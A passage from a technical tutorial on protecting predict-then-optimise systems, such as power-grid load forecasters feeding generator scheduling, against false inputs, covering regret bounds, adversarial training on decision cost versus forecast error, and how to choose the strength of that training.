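With $h=0.1$, an error of €2 moves 10 megawatts and costs €10 an hour. An error of €4 moves 20 megawatts and costs €40 an hour. Both errors would fail the unchanged-decision standard, although the first might cost too little to matter, so a regret limit makes more sense here.

Halving the curvature $h$ doubles both the shift in output and the regret. When the objective is flatter, the options differ less in value, so a small prediction error moves the optimiser's choice further. The matrix $P_H$ in the theorem of Lee and colleagues captures the same effect for other problems, since it is larger in directions in which the objective is flatter.

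Regret also grows with the square of the error in other smooth problems, so halving the error cuts the regret to a quarter. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved this for controllers that steer a system using estimated dynamics, where an earlier guarantee had grown in proportion to the error. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives an example in which a planner places a hub for customers whose frustration rises with the square of their distance from it. The regret is exactly the squared distance between the chosen site and the best one.

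### A general bound on regret

A cruder bound covers smooth decisions and sudden jumps alike. It needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that the cost of any fixed decision changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the true value:

$$|c(z,y)-c(z,y')|\le L\,\|y-y'\|.$$

Johnson-Yu and colleagues derive the bound by comparing two decisions, the one the optimiser chose, $z^*(\hat y)$, and the best one, $z^*(y)$. Replacing the true value $y$ with the prediction $\hat y$ changes the cost of each by at most $L\|\hat y-y\|$. Therefore

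$$R(\hat y,y)\le \underbrace{c(z^*(\hat y),\hat y)-c(z^*(y),\hat y)}_{\le\,0}+2L\,\|\hat y-y\|.$$

The bracketed difference cannot be positive, because $z^*(\hat y)$ is the cheapest decision under the prediction. What remains is

$$R(\hat y,y)\le 2L\,\|\hat y-y\|.$$

The regret therefore stays within a limit $T$ if the prediction error is at most $T/(2L)$. With $L$ = €50 per megawatt and $T$ = €400, the permitted error is 4 megawatts.

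The 4-megawatt limit applies to the total prediction error, including what the predictor gets wrong without an attack. If the ordinary error in some hour is 1 megawatt, an attacker can add only 3 megawatts before the guarantee no longer holds. Johnson-Yu and colleagues mainly studied a different threat, in which the true value drifts by up to $r$ after the decision. This drift adds $Lr$ to the bound. If demand could drift by 2 megawatts, the permitted prediction error would fall from 4 megawatts to 3.

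The bound is of little use when breaking a constraint is very expensive. If the operator values lost supply at €10,000 per megawatt, $L$ is at least 10,000 and a €400 limit permits an error of at most 0.02 megawatts. If the model allows no shortages, their cost is infinite and no value of $L$ works. Using spare capacity for the constraints and a separate regret limit for the remaining costs is better for these problems.

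### Why the bound is often loose

The factor of 2 is needed because the error can lower the predicted cost of the chosen decision and raise that of the best decision, each by the maximum amount. Suppose a trader must either buy or sell 50 megawatt-hours today and reverse the trade tomorrow. The price will rise by €4, but the forecast shows a tiny fall. The trader sells and loses €200 instead of gaining €200, so the regret is €400. The bound is just over €400, since $L$ is 50 and the error is just over €4. No smaller factor would therefore be safe for every problem.

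Most decisions are less extreme. In the scheduling cost that Donti and colleagues used, a shortage of $v$ units costs $50v+\tfrac12v^2$ and a surplus costs $0.5v+\tfrac12v^2$. Suppose the optimiser schedules exactly the forecast amount and errors are at most 4 units. The steepest slope of the cost in that range is 54, so the bound for a 4-unit error is 432. The actual regret is 208 if the forecast is too low and 10 if it is too high. The bound is about twice the actual regret in the first case and 43 times in the second, because it uses the same constant for shortages and surpluses.

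The bound also ignores how rarely a prediction lies close to a boundary. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) studies the average regret that small errors in predicted costs add to a linear programme. An error of size $e$ can change the decision only if the costs lie within about $e$ of a boundary, and the share of such cases is roughly proportional to $e$. Each change adds regret that is also roughly proportional to $e$. The average regret therefore grows with $e^2$, even though regret in any single case jumps when the decision changes.

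Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues tested this square law on feasible regions shaped like a triangle, a pentagon and a cube. They measured slopes between 1.98 and 2.02 on a logarithmic plot, where an exact square law gives a slope of 2. The match weakened as the errors grew.

An average over ordinary days may be the wrong measure if an attacker can choose when to strike. Most daily attacks would fail to change the decision because the margin is wide, but an attacker who waits for narrow margins can change it nearly every time. The damage per attack then grows roughly in proportion to the error. This is inferred from the argument above rather than from an experiment with attackers. It suggests using the square law to limit average regret and the Lipschitz bound to limit regret on every single decision.

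Sometimes a problem's structure allows a tighter bound. For the factory that runs in the cheapest $K$ hours, the Lipschitz bound per megawatt of consumption is $2K$ times the largest price error. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples for language models, proves the same bound for picking the $K$ highest-scoring items, and a sharper one that replaces $K$ with the number of items wrongly left out. With eight running hours and price errors of up to €3, the general bound is €48 per megawatt. If the attack swaps only two hours, the sharper bound is €12.

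The figure $T/(2L)$ is therefore a safe starting point, but meeting it may take far more training than the decision needs. If the optimiser runs quickly, the developer can feed it past predictions with errors of 4, 8 or 12 megawatts added in each direction and record the regret. This gives a more realistic limit, though only for the days and errors tested.

### From the decision back to the input

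The limits so far apply to the prediction, but the attacker changes the inputs. A linear forecaster makes the connection easy to see. It predicts

$$\hat y=b+\sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where each input $x_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and the weights $w_i$ are in megawatts. If the attacker can change every input by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift in the forecast is

$$\Delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

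The attacker lowers the forecast as far as possible by reducing every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) made the same point about logistic regression, a simple classifier built on a weighted sum, where following the sign of each weight gives exactly the most damaging change.

Suppose the weights are 200 megawatts for temperature, −120 for wind speed and 80 for humidity. Their absolute values add up to 400. With an epsilon of 0.02, the attacker can lower the forecast by 4 megawatts through temperature, 2.4 through wind and 1.6 through humidity, or 8 in total. If the uncorrupted forecast is 106 and the second generator starts at 100, the margin is 6 megawatts, so the 8-megawatt attack switches that generator off. To protect this decision, training must bring the sum of absolute weights down to 6/0.02,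 or 300 megawatts.

If each input has its own limit $\varepsilon_i$, the shift is $\sum_i\varepsilon_i|w_i|$, so an input with a large weight but a small limit may add less to it than one with a small weight but a large limit.

Adversarial training puts direct pressure on this sum. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proves that the worst squared error within the budget is

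$$\Big(|y-\hat y|+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)^2.$$

Training against the worst input therefore means reducing both the ordinary error and the weights. The formula also gives the total error that a regret limit allows. With a limit of 4 megawatts and an ordinary error of 1, the attack can add at most 3, so the sum of weights must fall to 150. That is half of what the 6-megawatt margin required, although a regret limit is supposed to be more lenient. The difference comes from using a general bound instead of the actual cost of switching a generator.

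A neural network has no single set of weights to add up, so the developer has to search for the largest shift or prove a limit on it. Kurtz and van Parys warn that formal worst-case limits on such a model's errors can so far exceed its typical errors that planning for the worst case becomes useless.

### Counting the exposed hours

One forecaster covers many hours, with different margins. The table shows for which of five hours an attacker could flip the decision, assuming an epsilon of 0.02 and an attack in the harmful direction.

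| Margin | Largest sum of weights that protects the hour | Shift of 8 MW (sum of 400) | Shift of 5 MW (sum of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 MW | 150 MW | exposed | exposed |
| 6 MW | 300 MW | exposed | safe |
| 9 MW | 450 MW | safe | safe |
| 15 MW | 750 MW | safe | safe |
| 30 MW | 1,500 MW | safe | safe |

Reducing the shift from 8 megawatts to 5 cuts the number of exposed hours from two to one. A smaller reduction may not protect either hour. For example, lowering the sum of weights from 400 to 310 would still leave a shift of 6.2 megawatts, and both hours would remain exposed. Protecting the last hour requires a sum of 150, and it may be cheaper to cover that hour with extra reserve than to weaken the forecaster's response to weather in all five hours.

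With a year of data, the developer can plot the share of hours whose margin is at or below each value. Liu and colleagues call such a curve the near-degeneracy function and use it to estimate how often a prediction is too close to a boundary to trust. In this case, the curve gives the share of decisions exposed to a given shift in the prediction. A little more training would protect many hours where the curve is steep, but few where it is flat. The curve treats all hours alike, so the developer should also check how serious a wrong decision would be in the exposed hours.

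Retraining changes the forecasts, so the old margins are out of date. Zhang and colleagues, who retrain a predictor with less weight on harmful data, recompute the margins and the nearest boundaries after each of five rounds. Suppose that retraining in the example reduces the largest shift to 5 megawatts but also lowers the second hour's forecast from 106 to 104. The margin for that hour falls to 4 megawatts, so an attacker can still flip the decision, although the table lists the hour as safe. If the new forecast were 98, the operator would leave the second generator off even without an attack.

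## Training against forecast error or against decision cost

Retraining can protect an hour by making the forecast less sensitive to false inputs or by moving the forecast to a safer value. Which of these happens depends on what the simulated attack maximises and on what the predictor minimises. Each can be either forecast error or decision cost:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[\ell_{\text{model}}(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big],\qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal U(x)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y).$$

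Suppose demand will be 120 megawatts, the uncorrupted forecast is 121, and an attacker can shift the forecast by 10 megawatts in either direction. Each missing megawatt costs the operator €1,900 and each unneeded one €100. An attacker who wants to maximise forecast error shifts the forecast to 131, because an error of 11 is larger than an error of 9, and the operator loses €1,100. An attacker who wants to maximise decision cost shifts it to 111, and the operator loses €17,100. A developer who simulates only attacks on forecast error would train on the mistake that costs the operator less.

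The predictor's loss also matters. Without an attack, one forecaster might be exactly right while another always forecasts 9 megawatts too much. An attacker can still shift either forecast by 10 megawatts.

| Forecast without an attack | Worst squared error | Worst cost | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | 100 | €19,000 | €0 |
| 129 MW | 361 | €1,900 | €900 |

Training on squared error favours the first forecaster, so it can reduce the harm only by making the forecast less sensitive to the inputs. Training on decision cost favours the second, whose safety margin cuts the worst cost by nine-tenths even though the attacker can move the forecast just as far. An operator could get the same protection by adding 9 megawatts of reserve to the first forecaster's prediction, so part of the benefit of decision-cost training may be available without retraining.

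### How E2E-AT works

*E2E-AT* (end-to-end adversarial training) is the most detailed published method for training on decision cost against false inputs. Xu and colleagues built it around a forecaster that predicts the hourly load at each node of a 14-node grid. Its 88 inputs are six weather readings per node and four calendar values. The simulated attacker can alter only the weather readings, because an operator could easily check the calendar values.

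The next step is dispatch, which chooses the output $P_g$ of each generator. It minimises generation cost while meeting the forecast load at every node and respecting the limits on generators and lines. Redispatch keeps those outputs fixed and makes up any mismatch with the actual load by shedding load $P_{ls}$ or storing surplus power $P_{gs}$. The total cost is

$$L=c_g^\top P_g+c_{ls}^\top P_{ls}+c_{gs}^\top P_{gs},$$

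with shedding by far the most expensive item and generation the cheapest. Minimising this total is equivalent to minimising regret, because the best possible cost depends on the actual load and not on the forecast.

Both the attack and the training need to know how the cost changes when an input changes. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_g}\cdot\frac{\partial P_g}{\partial \hat y}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x}.$$

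The last factor is the ordinary gradient of a neural network. The middle one is harder, because a solver finds the schedule by search and there is no formula to differentiate. But the best schedule always satisfies a set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which state that no permitted change would lower the cost. Write them as $g(z,\hat y)=0$, where $z$ is the solution. If the forecast changes slightly, $z$ has to change so that the equations still hold, which gives

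$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \hat y}=-\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial \hat y}.$$

For example, suppose the cheaper of two generators is running at its limit of 100 megawatts and the other supplies the remaining 20. The equations are $z_1=100$ and $z_1+z_2=\hat y$. Raising the forecast by 1 megawatt leaves the first generator's output unchanged and raises the second's by 1 megawatt, so the derivatives are 0 and 1. They are informative even though the costs are linear, because the predictor estimates the power required rather than the costs.

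PGD can use this gradient to alter the weather inputs and raise the cost. Xu and colleagues used seven steps of $2\varepsilon/7$, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and kept every input between 0 and 1.

Following the gradient can lead to the wrong peak. In the example above, the uncorrupted forecast of 121 is slightly too high, so raising it further increases the cost. The search therefore climbs to 131 and finds a loss of €1,100, although lowering the forecast could produce a loss of €17,100. Starting from several random points makes this mistake less likely. Xu and colleagues used three starting points for each example when testing their models and kept the worst result.

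The weight update uses the same chain of derivatives, but ends at the network's parameters $\theta$ instead of its inputs. The cost can rise sharply when a constraint starts to bind, so Xu and colleagues capped the size of each gradient at 2. In their gradient analysis, the average uncapped size under a weather attack was about 450,000 before adversarial training. The cap kept the direction of a typical gradient but discarded nearly all of its size, so a batch of extremely expensive hours would probably change the network little more than a batch of moderately expensive ones.

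Solving two optimisation problems at every PGD step is slow, since together they have more than 60 variables and 150 constraints. Xu and colleagues reused each step's gradients to update both the attack and the network, repeated this seven times on the same batch, and divided the number of passes through the data by seven. With 1,000 examples, batches of 32 and 100 passes through the data, this requires solving the pair of problems about 100,000 times instead of 800,000. However, the earliest updates on each batch train the network against an attack that has barely begun.

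Xu and colleagues first trained the network on squared error, then on decision cost with unaltered inputs, and finally on decision cost under attack. The forecaster was therefore already accurate when training on decision cost began.

They also proved that training has to include the optimiser's actual behaviour. Accepting any schedule that satisfies the constraints, even one the optimiser would not choose, simplifies training and can lower the training loss. But in operation the optimiser picks its own schedule, and the resulting loss is never lower than that of a predictor trained with the optimiser's real choices.

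### What the comparison shows

The main experiment used 1,000 random hours from an open dataset of Texas weather and load, mapped onto a modified version of a standard 14-node test grid. Xu and colleagues raised the loads until the grid could only just meet them, which probably made shortages more common than they would be on a grid with ample reserve. The table gives average costs for a training budget of 0.02. Every test attack was designed to maximise decision cost.

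| Trained on | Clean | Attack of 0.01 | Attack of 0.02 | Attack of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision cost, no attacks | 201.6 | 653.6 | 1,188.5 | 1,792.1 |
| Forecast error, with attacks | 396.5 | 676.6 | 978.3 | 1,278.4 |
| Decision cost, with attacks | 219.1 | 445.2 | 745.0 | 1,106.1 |

Adversarial training on decision cost gave lower costs than adversarial training on forecast error in every column. Under the smallest attack, the forecaster adversarially trained on forecast error did slightly worse than the one trained without attacks.

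An attack of 0.02 added 582 to the cost of the forecaster trained on forecast error and 526 to that of the forecaster trained on decision cost, so these figures don't show that training on decision cost makes a forecaster much better at resisting the attack itself. The attacked costs differ by 233, but 177 of that difference is present without any attack. Ordinary decision-focused learning could explain much of the difference, since it lowers costs on clean data too. Separating that effect from resistance to the attack would require a forecaster trained on forecast error without attacks, which the table does not include.

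The appendix doesn't include one either, but its evidence is better. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 8,760 hours of 2019, held back a fifth for testing, and tried larger budgets. This table shows the results with a budget of 0.04 for both training and attack.

| Trained on | Clean | Attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision cost, no attacks | 220.3 | 2,366.2 | 2,145.9 |
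| Forecast error, with attacks | 462.3 | 1,300.0 | 837.7 |
| Decision cost, with attacks | 429.1 | 755.7 | 326.6 |
| Decision cost, attacked and clean examples | 280.9 | 972.0 | 691.1 |

Here the two forecasters trained only on attacked examples have similar clean costs, but the attack raises the cost of the one trained on decision cost by less than half as much. This is much stronger evidence that the loss itself makes the difference. Adding clean examples to the decision-cost training weakens the protection somewhat, but the result is still better than training on forecast error in both columns.

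The labels on the last two rows appear to give the weight on attacked examples. In the method's formula, a weight $\alpha$ multiplies the clean cost, so $\alpha=1$ would mean no adversarial training. But the rows that Xu and colleagues label 1.0 clearly reflect adversarial training, and usually show more protection than those labelled 0.5.

The appendix also allows a rough estimate of the clean cost of the missing forecaster, one trained on forecast error without attacks. Training on forecast error gave a clean cost of 646.4 at a training budget of 0.06, 462.3 at 0.04 and 356.9 at 0.015. A line through the last two points reaches about 294 at a budget of zero, compared with 220.3 for decision-focused learning without attacks. On that estimate, about 70 of the 242 extra clean cost at a budget of 0.04 comes from using forecast error as the loss, and about 170 from the adversarial training.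 A line through two points is weak evidence, but a developer can settle the question for a particular system by training the missing model.

### Attacks on the optimiser's parameters

Training on decision cost can also protect against some false data that never passes through the predictor. Xu and colleagues tested this with the susceptance of transmission lines, which affects how power divides among routes through a grid. Susceptance can vary with temperature, and operators can adjust it electronically. In the experiment, the operator forecast load and scheduled generators without knowing the altered values, which were then used in redispatch.

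When an attacker chose changes of up to 15 per cent in susceptance, the average cost for the forecaster trained on decision cost without attacks rose from 201.6 to 3,468.4. Random changes of up to the same size raised it only to 655.5. After adversarial training on false weather with a budget of 0.02, the attacked cost was 3,334.0 with decision cost as the loss and 3,923.6 with forecast error. Training directly against altered susceptance reduced the attacked cost to 453.2 and raised the cost without an attack only to 214.0.

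Training on forecast error cannot target this attack, because susceptance does not appear in the squared error. A forecaster trained on decision cost can instead learn to shift its estimates so that the schedule leaves spare capacity on vulnerable lines. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar effect, in which the trained network produces forecasts for which roughly the same constraints stay binding. Such a forecast is partly chosen for its effect on the schedule, so it could mislead other users who treat it as a plain estimate of demand.

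Protection against one kind of attack did not reliably carry over to the other. In the larger experiment, training on false weather with a budget of 0.04 cut the cost under a 15 per cent susceptance attack from 3,679.3 to 656.0. But training on 15 per cent susceptance changes gave no protection against false weather at 0.04, where the cost was 2,552.3, compared with 2,366.2 without adversarial training. In the smaller experiment, training on susceptance did reduce the damage from false weather, sometimes by more than training on false weather did.

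Xu and colleagues conjecture that the threat with the larger gradients dominates the training. In their larger experiment, the gradients from false weather were roughly ten times those from altered susceptance, even though both attacks had about the same effect on cost. Training on both attacks is safer if the threat model includes both. At budgets of 0.04 and 10 per cent, this reduced the cost of a combined attack of that size from 4,287.7 to 608.8.

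Securing the optimiser's data is still the more direct remedy. Training is more useful for parameters that vary for ordinary reasons, such as the effect of temperature on a line, because security measures can't prevent that variation.

### When the true values shift

Johnson-Yu and colleagues ran the full comparison missing from *E2E-AT*, covering both losses, each with and without simulated attacks. However, their threat is a harmful shift of up to $r$ in the true values, not an altered input. In a hospital, for example, a new variant of a virus could put more patients in beds than past data suggested. The results are therefore relevant to the choice of loss, but do not measure protection against corrupted predictions.

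For a given prediction $\hat y$, the worst shift is

$$e^*=\arg\max_{\|e\|\le r} c\big(z^*(\hat y),\,y+e\big).$$

Robust two-stage training minimises the squared error between the prediction and the shifted value $y+e^*$. Robust decision-focused learning minimises the decision cost $c(z^*(\hat y),y+e^*)$. The simulated shift maximises decision cost in both methods, so only the predictor's loss differs.

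This kind of training also takes less computation than training on false inputs. The shift comes after the decision, so the search for the worst shift can keep the decision fixed. A false input changes the forecast, so *E2E-AT* has to solve for a new schedule at each step of the attack.

Johnson-Yu and colleagues asked when anticipating a shift can help at all. They call a problem *defendable* at the true value $y$ if planning for some other value gives a lower worst-case cost:

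$$\max_{\|e\|\le r} c\big(z^*(\hat y),y+e\big)\;<\;\max_{\|e\|\le r} c\big(z^*(y),y+e\big)\quad\text{for some }\hat y.$$

The generator example is defendable because changing the plan can reduce the worst-case loss. If demand can shift by 10 megawatts from 120, planning for 120 risks a loss of €19,000, while planning for 129 risks €1,900. But if a missing megawatt and an unneeded one each cost €1,000, planning for 120 risks €10,000 and planning for 129 risks €19,000. In that case, any move away from 120 increases the worst-case loss because it puts the plan further from one end of the range.

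They proved that, under conditions on the shape of the objective, no problem is defendable if every shift of size $r$ does equal harm to the decision that is best for $y$. Two-stage training, decision-focused learning and their robust versions then share the same solution, which is to predict $y$ itself. A gain therefore requires some shifts to do more harm than others, though the theorem does not show that this asymmetry is sufficient. Even in a defendable problem, robust two-stage training leads to predicting $y$, so only robust decision-focused learning takes advantage of the asymmetry.

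These proofs assume a predictor flexible enough to give any answer for each example. Johnson-Yu and colleagues tested more limited predictors on four tasks, with 30 random seeds each.

| Task | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the number of hospital beds | Asymmetric | Decision-focused learning beat both two-stage methods; its robust version did better still under large shifts |
| Picking the most useful resource | Asymmetric | Decision-focused learning beat both two-stage methods; its robust version varied less between runs |
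| Dividing money among stocks | Symmetric | Both robust methods beat their standard versions |
| Choosing websites for advertisements | Symmetric | All methods performed similarly, with decision-focused learning slightly ahead of two-stage |

The hospital results fit the generator example, since the decision-focused predictors learned to overestimate the number of beds, even without simulated shifts. In both asymmetric tasks, changing the loss helped more than adding shifts to two-stage training. Johnson-Yu and colleagues suggest trying standard decision-focused learning before robust two-stage training. For the hospital, adding shifts to decision-focused learning brought a statistically significant gain only at the larger budgets of 3, 4 and 5.

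The stock results differ from the theory, which predicts no gain from simulated shifts when the objective is symmetric. Johnson-Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited predictor. Robust two-stage training also had a smaller prediction error than standard two-stage training in this task, so the simulated shifts may have helped partly by reducing overfitting, though the experiment did not test this.

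Robust decision-focused learning beat robust two-stage training for most combinations of training and test budgets, most clearly when the two budgets were close. It could do worse when training had prepared for large shifts that did not occur, because protecting against them raises the decision cost even when nothing goes wrong.

In the generator example, the cost depends only on the gap between forecast and demand, so the figures are the same whether an attacker shifts the forecast or demand itself shifts. Training cannot reduce a shift in demand, but it can make the forecaster less sensitive to false inputs. Adversarial training on inputs can therefore help even when costs are symmetric and a safety margin is useless.

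### Good decisions from inaccurate predictions

A predictor trained to improve decisions can have large errors and still lead to good choices. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested whether this makes it fragile. He compared ten decision-focused methods, with a two-stage model as a baseline, under attacks that altered the predictor's inputs. Each attack took a single gradient step, with a budget of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15, to maximise either prediction error or regret.

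The clearest result came from a knapsack task, in which the optimiser picks the most valuable half-hours of an electricity market without exceeding a capacity. For the methods with the lowest regret on clean data, results changed least when the attack maximised prediction error and most when it maximised regret. Methods with high regret on clean data showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested only with attacks on prediction error would therefore have ranked the methods' robustness to attacks on regret in almost the reverse order.

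The other tasks were choosing a portfolio and finding the shortest path across maps from the game *Warcraft*. On these tasks, the models generally resisted both attacks, and most had small prediction errors. Farhat proposes that decisions are robust when they come from predictions close to the truth, and fragile when the predictor reaches good decisions from inaccurate values. This is plausible because, if only the final choice matters, a predictor can put the best option just ahead of the next one, leaving a narrow decision margin. But the three tasks also differ in other ways, including the predictor and the kind of decision, so accuracy may not be the cause.

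Farhat's measure of robustness also favours models that were poor to begin with. It records how much regret changes under attack, and a model that already makes bad choices has less room to get worse. A model can therefore score as less robust than another and still have lower regret under attack. The attack on regret also used the same smoothed approximation that each method used in training. If that approximation gives poor gradients, the attack will be weak and the model will look more robust than it is.

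Farhat did not test adversarial training, so the benchmark does not show which loss to use for it. The benchmark also omits how the two-stage model responds to attacks on regret. It is useful as a warning that a decision-focused predictor needs testing with attacks on decision cost, even if its regret on clean inputs is low.

### Putting the protection in the optimiser

The min-max problem with false inputs and regret is hard even for a linear predictor. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, point out that it is non-convex and cannot be solved directly. *E2E-AT* accepts an approximate answer from gradient search. Caunhye and colleagues change the problem instead. They assume that the predicted costs $\hat c$ may be wrong by up to $\lambda$ and have the optimiser choose the decision $w$ with the lowest worst-case cost:

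$$\min_{w}\ \hat c^\top w+\lambda\|w\|_*.$$

The second term is the most that an error of size $\lambda$ can add to the cost. If $\lambda$ limits the Euclidean length of the error, this term encourages the optimiser to spread its choices. An operator who needs 100 megawatts from suppliers at €40 and €46 would normally buy everything from the cheaper one. With $\lambda$ = €10, the optimiser buys about 73 megawatts from the cheaper supplier and 27 from the other. If the predicted costs are right, splitting the purchase costs about €160 an hour more.

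The predictor then trains on the decisions of this cautious optimiser, using a convex substitute for the true loss that standard solvers can handle. In experiments on a network flow model, Caunhye and colleagues report that the method consistently performs better on new data and trains more stably than standard methods.

For a linear predictor with weights $B$, a false input $\delta$ shifts the predicted costs by $B\delta$, so smaller weights would reduce the harm. Caunhye and colleagues simplify this to a shift whose maximum size is the same however sensitive the predictor is, so their method does not directly reward making the predictor less sensitive. The method suits general uncertainty about the predictions better than it suits an attacker with known limits on each input.

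### Choosing the loss

Decision cost is the better loss when mistakes in one direction do far more harm than mistakes in the other, and the developer knows the optimiser well enough to include it in training. Power scheduling meets both conditions, and the larger *E2E-AT* experiment directly supports using decision cost there, but the evidence comes from one small grid with little spare capacity. Of the two losses, only decision cost can also prepare the predictor for changes in the optimiser's parameters.

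Forecast error is the better training loss when several optimisers use the same forecast, or when prices and constraints change often. A predictor trained on decision cost builds a safety margin for one set of costs into its output. If the price of a shortage changes, the margin will be wrong. If the operator also adds the usual reserve, the margin and the reserve cover the same risk. Forecast error is also safer if the attack budget is uncertain and probably too high, and it may be the only practical loss if the optimiser takes minutes to solve.

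A developer can train the predictor to minimise forecast error while simulating attacks that have a different aim. For the factories that run in the cheapest hours, a developer could simulate the attack that reverses the daily price pattern and still train the predictor on squared error. This combination needs no gradient through the optimiser and adds no deliberate bias to the forecast. *E2E-AT* did not test it, so its advantage is only inferred from how the attacks work.

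When a developer can train on either forecast error or decision cost, the most informative comparison uses four predictors, two trained on each loss, one with simulated attacks and one without. All four use the same data and starting point. The developer then tests each one with attacks designed to raise decision cost. If the predictor trained on decision cost without attacks stays within the regret limit, adversarial training may be unnecessary. If an accurate forecast with some extra reserve does as well as the best of the four, it is the simpler solution, and the operator can adjust the reserve without retraining.

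## Setting the strength of the training

Comparing those four predictors shows whether adversarial training helps and which loss suits the task, but not how strong the simulated attacks should be. To find that out, the developer has to train several predictors against attacks of different strengths and compare them.

### A selection procedure

1. Fix the acceptance standard, such as a regret limit, and the attacks it has to cover. Set a separate limit on how much worse decisions may become when nobody attacks.
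2. Train a series of predictors of rising strength, beginning with no adversarial training. Change one setting at a time, usually epsilon.
3. Measure them all on unaltered data that played no part in their training, and discard any that exceed the clean-data limit.
4. Attack the remaining predictors with the full budget of the threat model, and keep the weakest one that meets the acceptance standard.

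Published work on load forecasting supports checking a predictor's performance on clean data first. Stronger adversarial training usually makes a model worse on ordinary inputs, so we infer that it is best to keep the predictor with the weakest adversarial training that meets the operator's standard. Stronger training would cost the operator money every day for protection beyond that standard.

In an example with invented figures, an operator accepts a regret of up to €400 in any hour under attack, and an average extra cost of up to €60 an hour when there is no attack. The developer trains five predictors and attacks each with a budget of 0.04.

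| Training epsilon | Extra clean cost per hour | Highest regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €2,100 |
| 0.01 | €15 | €900 |
| 0.02 | €30 | €430 |
| 0.03 | €50 | €310 |
| 0.04 | €85 | €260 |

The developer keeps the predictor trained at 0.03. Training at 0.04 gives the lowest regret but exceeds the clean-data limit. Training at 0.02 narrowly fails the limit under attack, so 0.025 may be worth trying. If no predictor met both limits, the developer would have to change something else, such as the reserve or the alarm limit on the weather data.

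The clean-data limit is necessary because a predictor can resist every attack by ignoring its inputs. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from microscope images of tissue. With six of the ten settings tried for one training method, the network was right on 18.64 per cent of images, with or without an attack, because it had learned to give the most common answer every time. A load forecaster that always predicted the yearly average would also resist every attack, but it would be useless.

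Retraining with the same settings from a different random start can also change the result a lot. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' comparisons, a method averaged 16 per cent accuracy under attack, give or take 22 points between runs. The developer should therefore train with each setting several times. The developer also needs to test every retrained version, because a pass applies only to the network that was tested.

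### Selecting a load forecaster

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this procedure in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their network predicts the next day's average load from the past week's 168 hourly loads. They trained it on data from 2004 and 2005 for one zone in a public forecasting competition, and tested it on 2006. Without adversarial training, its average error was 7.6 per cent.

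The simulated attacker falsifies the past loads in one of three patterns. A scaling attack multiplies the loads in a run of consecutive hours by a constant, a ramping attack raises the loads gradually and then brings them back down, and a random attack multiplies the loads in hours scattered through the week. Tang and colleagues applied each pattern once, before training began. This is much faster than PGD, but the attacks don't adapt to the network as it learns.

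They first required the error on clean data to stay below 10 per cent. The table gives that error, in per cent, for networks trained on scaling attacks against the most recent hours.

| Loads multiplied by | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| 1.4 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| 1.6 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 15.7 | 18.3 |
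| 1.8 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 15.3 | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 20.7 | 24.6 |

Eight of the 25 settings met the limit. Tang and colleagues then tested the networks trained at those settings against scaling attacks of many sizes. The more strongly trained networks tended to do better, which left three candidates, trained with loads multiplied by 1.2 for six hours, by 1.4 for four hours, or by 2 for two hours. These performed about equally well, and the team chose the one trained with doubled loads. They picked one network for each of the other patterns in the same way, then compared the three chosen networks under all the patterns.

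Under strong attacks, each winning network made smaller errors than the ordinary network, even when the attack followed a pattern that the winner had not trained on. Under weak attacks, or none, it did slightly worse. The three winners had nearly the same clean error and performed similarly, which suggests that the clean-data limit mattered more than the choice of pattern. When Tang and colleagues allowed clean errors of roughly 15 or 20 per cent, the networks did even better under strong attacks and worse under weak ones.

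This selection method sets no required performance under attack, so it ends up close to the strongest training that the limit on clean-data error allows. The error on clean data rose by more than a quarter, from 7.6 to 9.8 per cent. A network with a clean-data error of 8.7 per cent might have protected the operator well enough, but we cannot tell without a required performance to judge it against. Tang and colleagues used the 2006 data both to choose the networks and to report their performance, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new data.

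The attacks used to compare the chosen networks pose a further problem for anyone scheduling generators, because they all inflate the past loads. This tends to push the forecast up, whereas Chen and colleagues found that forecasts pushed down caused the load shedding. A network that has learned to discount inflated loads might even forecast too low when the loads are genuine. The percentage error would not show this, because it treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike. An operator who adopts the procedure should therefore use decision cost in both limits and include attacks that lower the loads.

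### How many examples to alter

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied how many of the 32 examples in each of an image classifier's training batches were altered. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, with attack budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

| Altered images per batch | Clean | Attack of 8 | Attack of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 78.3 | 69.4 | 65.8 |
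| 8 | 78.1 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 75.8 |

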